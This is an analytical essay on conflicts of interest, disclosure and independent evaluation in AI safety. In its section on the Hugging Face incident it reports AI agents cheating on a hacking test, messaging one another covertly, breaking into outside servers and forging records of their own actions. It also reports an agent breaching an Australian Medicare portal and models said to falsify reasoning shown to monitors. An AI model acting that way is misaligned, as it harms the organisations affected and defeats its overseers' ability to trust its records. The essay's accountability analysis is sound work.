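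Labs could write such a rule into their own policies, and they probably should for posts that praise products. A rule covering everything staff say about AI would be riskier, because many employees would sometimes forget it, giving a company another common violation to cite when it wanted to fire a critic. A professional association could avoid that problem by publishing a standard that employers don't enforce, as the AEA does for newspaper columns.

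### Do financial interests affect research?

The most thorough evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report results favourable to the manufacturer and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 out of every 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of every 100 sponsored studies would.

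The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The difference probably came from decisions that those checks miss, like comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Interpretation seems to have mattered too, because conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

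AI labs make similar choices when they decide which tests to run on a model and which rival models to include. A comparison can be technically sound and still favour the company that designed it, as OpenAI acknowledged when it tested Anthropic's models. But the Cochrane figures shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because what counts as success is more settled in drug trials.

University researchers also have ties to AI companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Among AI faculty at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Of 33 who had worked on AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie if past internships, sabbaticals and joint appointments are included.

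That is a very broad definition, since an internship ten years ago probably has little effect on someone's judgement today. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. Their comparison shows that tech and tobacco companies have similar means of influence, but it doesn't show that their effects are similar. It still undermines the idea that the public can avoid conflicts of interest by listening to professors instead of lab employees.

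### How often do researchers leave their ties out?

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, measured how often researchers fail to disclose ties to industry. They examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records to see whether any of the 1,210 authors had been funded by, worked for or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's own disclosure period of three to five years.

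They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified a tie from only 20% of the papers, even by checking the affiliations, acknowledgements and funding notes. Of 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% (about 95) had ties, making those declarations false or at least incomplete.

About a third of the 80 academic editors also had at least one tie, and these editors handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor. None of these ties appeared in the published articles. Editors are supposed to step aside when a recent co-author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with ties failed to do so for 11% of the papers they handled, and found no such failures among independent editors.

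Industry ties were also unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. That would suit companies that prefer to blame their users, but it doesn't prove that money changed anyone's research, because the companies may have funded people who were already interested in users.

These figures could be too high or too low. The team counted co-writing a paper with a Microsoft researcher as a tie even if no money changed hands and the new paper was about X. But when the team compared editors' CVs with public records, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor showed up in the records. The paper's least certain estimate is that only one in five articles was free of industry ties among authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to let journals name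 them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not detect share ownership, which is usually a lab employee's largest stake. In other respects AI commentary is easier to judge, because most lab employees name their current employer somewhere. Readers are more likely to miss old shares in a former employer, a partner's job, or an apparently independent academic's consulting contract.

In the paper's unusually full declaration, two of its authors reported that Google or Meta had paid for their accommodation at conferences, and that their research centre had received money from Microsoft. The paper suggests that independent researchers replace "no competing interests" with a sentence naming the kinds of ties they don't have. That wording would also suit a former lab employee who has sold all their shares, because a specific claim of independence is harder to exaggerate than a vague one.

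### Can disclosure make advice worse?

People who disclose a conflict may become more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some students guessed the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, acting as advisers, could study the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

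The students who guessed always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid for their partner's accuracy, while others earned more if their partner guessed too high. Half of the advisers with this conflict had it disclosed to their partners.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
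| A high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. Their partners discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their guesses rose by about a dollar and they earned less than people who knew nothing about the conflict. Cain and his co-authors suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel free to be biased once their partners have been warned.

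A lab employee could react the same way. After writing "I own shares, so take this with a pinch of salt", the engineer might feel freer to call Heron the safest model on the market. But the effect is probably weaker in public debate than in the experiment, where advisers were anonymous and would never deal with their partners again. A researcher on X has a reputation to protect, and thousands of readers can contradict an exaggerated claim. The effect is most likely to carry over to judgements like "safest", which are hard to disprove.

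### Do readers take any notice?

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, published by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues in 2012, tested how funding disclosures affect doctors' views of drug trials. The researchers sent summaries of invented trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. They randomly varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or no one as the funder.

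The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company, rather than the government, had funded the trial. If 50% of doctors would have prescribed a drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would have done so after a company-funded one. Doctors also rated the company-funded trials as less rigorous, although the methods were identical.

This only partly supports disclosure, because the doctors marked down excellent company trials about as much as poor ones. Some of them would therefore have rejected a sound result. Readers of AI commentary could make the same mistake if a disclosure led them to ignore a claim they could easily check, such as that a system card is missing.

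Disclosure may not change how experts judge a full paper. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (Leslie John and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in which 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts between 2014 and 2018. Reviewers randomly assigned to see the authors' full ICMJE disclosures before reviewing gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from the other reviewers. The scores did not differ significantly, even for manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict.

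The reviewers may have sensibly judged the research on its merits. They may also not have known how much to correct for the conflict of interest, because a disclosure shows that a company paid an author but not which of the author's many decisions the payment affected.

The doctors read a short summary in which the funder's name stood out, while the reviewers had a long manuscript and separate forms. A post on X is more like the summary, so a short disclosure in the post will probably affect readers more than a detailed page linked from a profile. The linked page is still useful to journalists and others who want to investigate.

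Research on economists suggests that the public cares about conflicts of interest when it hears of them. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), John Barrios and colleagues asked economists and a sample of the American public how much they would trust papers whose authors had various conflicts. Trust fell by more than a quarter on average. The survey drew attention to the conflicts, so the effect on someone scrolling past a post is likely to be smaller. Still, the result explains why an employee might prefer not to mention their shares.

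That reluctance may be the best argument for disclosure. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it made them more likely to turn it down, because they preferred to be able to tell people they had none. Cain's advisers had no such choice. A lab employee can't easily give up a salary, but can sell vested shares when the company allows it, or ask for cash instead of new equity. A disclosure rule might therefore do more good by changing what employees own than by changing how readers interpret their posts.

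### Would divestment work better?

Divestment means getting rid of the interest, usually by selling the shares, and finance already uses it. FINRA lets firms forbid analysts to hold any shares in companies they cover, and allows analysts to sell existing holdings under an approved plan. It also requires firms to stop analysts from buying or receiving pre-IPO shares in the kind of business they follow. AI labs do almost the opposite, since pre-IPO shares are a standard part of their employees' pay.

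The benefit of divestment depends on the employee's job. For the hypothetical employee considering a critical post, selling the $4 million in vested shares would remove only $2,000 of the expected loss and leave the $40,000 from the risk of dismissal. For the evaluator whose bad finding could delay a release, the same sale would remove $100,000 of the expected loss. Another $50,000 would remain on the $2 million in unvested equity, so the company would also have to replace that equity with cash.

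Employees often can't sell their shares when they want to, and putting the shares in a trust would not help if they knew what it held. FINRA's exception for blind trusts applies only if neither the analyst nor anyone in their household knows what the trust owns.

Employees who divest still depend on the lab for their jobs, and finance has rules for this as well. Investment bankers may not review an analyst's report before publication or influence the analyst's pay. Firms must prohibit retaliation against analysts whose unfavourable reports might hurt business. A lab could similarly end its communications team's power to approve safety researchers' papers and have a board committee review the researchers' pay. This would address the larger stake in the example. The comparison is imperfect because analysts mostly write about other companies, while a lab's safety researchers write about their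 own employer.

### What about recusal?

Recusal means stepping aside from a decision you have an interest in. ICMJE expects it of editors and reviewers, and it works well when someone equally qualified can take over. For public comment, recusal would mean staying silent, and the public would not have heard Boaz Barak's warning about Grok 4 or Hubinger's confirmation of what Coxon wrote.

Recusal is much more useful for decisions than for public comment. An employee with $4 million in shares can argue in public that a model is safe, and readers can make up their own minds. If the same employee decides whether the model is safe enough to release, outsiders can't discount that judgement before it takes effect. The editors who handled their co-authors' papers show that people can't always be relied on to step aside, so a lab would need someone else to enforce the rule.

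Recusal at a lab would also require someone else to take over the decision. At a journal, an editor with a conflict can usually pass a paper to a colleague without one. At a lab where nearly everyone owns equity, a colleague is likely to have the same conflict. The company would have to pay a few qualified people entirely in cash or give the decision to someone outside.

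## What does the public learn about AI safety, and what does it miss?

Disclosure and divestment can make a statement easier to trust, but they don't help if nobody makes the statement. Facts about AI safety mostly reach the public in five ways: the company publishes them, a named employee reveals them, an anonymous source tells a journalist, an outside evaluator such as METR reports them, or someone harmed by an AI system notices them.

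### Where did six safety facts come from?

| Fact | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (July 2025) | A software blogger and employees of rival labs | Days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, then METR and Redwood Research | 8 days until OpenAI's account, about six weeks until the evaluators' report |
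| OpenAI's agents misbehaved in 19 cases (mostly May and June 2026) | OpenAI | Up to about five months |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal (June 2026) | Probably OpenAI, by notifying the government | About three months before the government knew |
| Some Anthropic staff think AI could kill everyone within a decade (September 2026) | Named employees | Unknown, since they may have thought so for years |
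| Many staff doubt that their labs' strongest models can be released safely (November 2026) | Anonymous sources, through Axios | Unknown |

The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented of these, because three separate teams investigated it. Hugging Face's security staff detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion, and reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to the security company HiddenLayer. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* added that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release.

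*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a Redwood researcher, explained how the agents had organised themselves. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant to keep them apart. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and while looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

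About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful forgeries, all small.

Hugging Face could not have learned most of this from its own servers. But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine, and it excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but depends on OpenAI to explain much of why its safeguards failed.

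OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Few companies volunteer that much about their own failures, but OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and outsiders don't know how many it left out. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst. A complete log would show what share of OpenAI's cases the 19 represent.

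The breach of a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to become known than the Hugging Face attack. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that it happened in June but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". NPR reported that OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations they had affected, which is probably how Australia found out.

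If so, OpenAI may not have known about the breach for much of that time, which would point to poor monitoring rather than concealment. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but the operators of the Medicare portal apparently didn't, so the public had to wait for OpenAI to find the breach and report it.

### What did Axios report in November 2026?

The claim about the labs' strongest models is the most alarming of the six and the hardest to check. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were very hard, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted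 the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources are much better evidence than one unhappy employee. But some of them worked outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or 2,000. The article doesn't name any model that failed a particular test. It quotes one researcher's prediction that future models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The claim that today's internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it for human monitors, is Mills's summary of what researchers and other sources said.

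Readers also can't account for the sources' conflicts of interest. An anonymous source might own Anthropic shares, which had started trading five days earlier, and want investors to hear that the company has astonishing technology. Another might want to frighten legislators into stopping the training. Even an employee who discloses only their employer's name gives readers more information for judging such conflicts than an anonymous source does.

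The companies' own documents partly support the story. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily and the company had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell, so the decision may not have been about safety.

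OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is closer to what the sources described. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed and suspended access. These documents confirm that the labs have kept some capable models to themselves and have had trouble controlling at least one. They don't establish how many employees think such models can never be released.

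Neither company denied the report in the replies that Mills quoted. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack is an example of this, since the prototype behind it harmed another company without ever going on sale.

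### What can readers infer from silence?

Most lab employees have said nothing in public about safety. How reassuring that is depends on how free they are to talk.

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious safety problem, and a former employee who is free to speak has said nothing about one. Suppose such employees stay silent 50% of the time when there is a problem and 95% of the time when there is none, since people occasionally raise false alarms. Among 1,000 labs, each with one such former employee, 300 would have a problem, and 150 of their former employees would stay silent. At the 700 labs without a problem, 665 would stay silent. The reader should therefore lower the chance of a problem from 30% to about 18%, because 150 of the 815 silent employees come from labs with a problem.

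Now suppose the former employee has signed an agreement that discourages speaking. Suppose also that people under such agreements stay silent 95% of the time when there is a problem and 98% of the time when there is none. The same calculation puts the chance of a problem at 285 ÷ 971, or about 29%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the silence.

A reader who mistakes a bound speaker for a free one will estimate 18% when the correct estimate is 29%. Knowing that half of all former employees are bound doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which half. That reader would estimate 24%, which is too high if the speaker is free and too low if the speaker is bound.

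The mistake gets worse as more people stay silent:

| Who has stayed silent | Chance of a problem if they are free | Chance of a problem if they are bound |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 18% | 29% |
| Ten people | Under 0.1% | 24% |

The figures for ten people hold only if each person decides independently, which is unrealistic because colleagues influence one another. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, everyone who remained had the same new reason to be careful. People often think that if something were badly wrong, one of the staff would have said so. In early 2024, secret non-disparagement clauses bound many of OpenAI's former staff, so anyone who thought this about them was wrongly assuming they were all free to speak.

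An evaluator's silence can mislead in the same way. When METR (2026) published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR (2026) explained in February that, under its own rules, only the researchers directly involved learn which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename.

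METR now states at the top of its company assessments whether the developer removed anything important. The statement works like the canaries a few former OpenAI staff posted, except that readers know where to look for it and would notice if it were missing.

### What access do outside evaluators have?

Employees often know where the problems are but risk their jobs by describing them. Evaluators can't be dismissed in the same way, but they may not know where to look, and until recently they had little time to find out. According to dates miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

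Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to place its own staff inside labs, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But the argument is sound, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype involved and so a pre-release test would never have happened.

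In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work on those terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
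|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can still tell readers | Whether important findings depended on removed material | How removals limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

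OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody on the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thought only two of the four evaluators could really talk to staff.

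If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless Apollo can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could report it if the logs showed the gap. If Apollo couldn't get the logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the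 company influence whether Apollo can publish the testimony that an evaluator would find hardest to get elsewhere.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters more. The Hugging Face prototype was an internal-only model, and so were the models that worried Mills's sources. Transluce will study at least one such model, but the public will hear from it only about released models. The ban doesn't seem to apply to every evaluator, since METR's August report discussed the prototype at length.

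Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had formally requested delays twice. The public still doesn't know which models the requests concerned or what was wrong with them.

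### What did METR's access to Anthropic reveal?

In its first assessment from inside Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, the trend that had worried the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but "not yet" twofold. It gave METR a private version of the report.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public version was therefore accurate, but a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean a speed-up of 1.5.

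METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026, about 12 weeks after Anthropic's report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. No employee could safely have published that comparison with the threshold, because it relied on confidential figures.

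METR could not publish most of the reasons for its conclusions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, especially for a company calling for the industry to slow down. But other experts can't check METR's reasoning, and METR itself found much of the withheld evidence open to several interpretations.

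### What are the evaluators' own conflicts of interest?

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and relies on donations, which it won't accept from employees of frontier AI companies. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It did receive roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used those on the work itself.

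METR's need for access is a bigger problem, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back. Few lab employees have described a conflict's effect on their own work as precisely as METR did in a footnote to its Hugging Face report. METR wrote that it knew a harsh report might deter companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions.

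Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that under the standards that apply to accountants, METR would probably have to step aside from judging Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic can withdraw whatever power it gives METR.

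He is right that METR has no power of its own, and that Anthropic's chief executive made the arrangement sound better than it is by comparing METR's staff to bank examiners. Examiners work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. But METR's record doesn't look like that of a captured evaluator. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. Six months later, METR published its doubts about the August report too.

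Other evaluators have more ordinary conflicts. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. A month later, Anthropic said that evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture might meet that requirement and still be reluctant to upset such a large client.

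OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it. Goodfire declined, according to a report Mowshowitz relayed, and that counts in its favour. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

### Which facts come out, and which stay hidden?

Facts tend to come out quickly when someone outside the company has the evidence. Anyone could see that Grok 4 had no system card, and Hugging Face had its own server logs. Worried employees can state an opinion without revealing anything confidential, so the public also hears a good deal about what they believe. It now hears evaluators' overall verdicts too, though often without the evidence behind them.

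Delays and redactions are documented, but the public can only infer what stays hidden altogether. This most likely includes incidents confined to a company's own systems, bad test results for models it never released, and decisions to carry on despite a warning. The public has learned of some examples, but mostly by luck. Kolter's testimony came out because of a lawsuit, and the private wording of Anthropic's August report because METR had permission to read it. These are unlikely to be the only cases, though the rest may be less serious.

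The public picture of AI safety is probably too alarming in some respects and too reassuring in others. Frightened employees have more reason to talk to Axios than employees who think the problems are manageable, so reports about the mood inside the labs may exaggerate the fear. Reports about specific failures probably understate them, because a company controls most of the evidence and has something to lose by releasing it. These are guesses about the direction of each bias, and nobody has measured the size of either. An anonymous staff survey would test the first guess, and an evaluator could test the second by comparing a complete incident log with the published cases.
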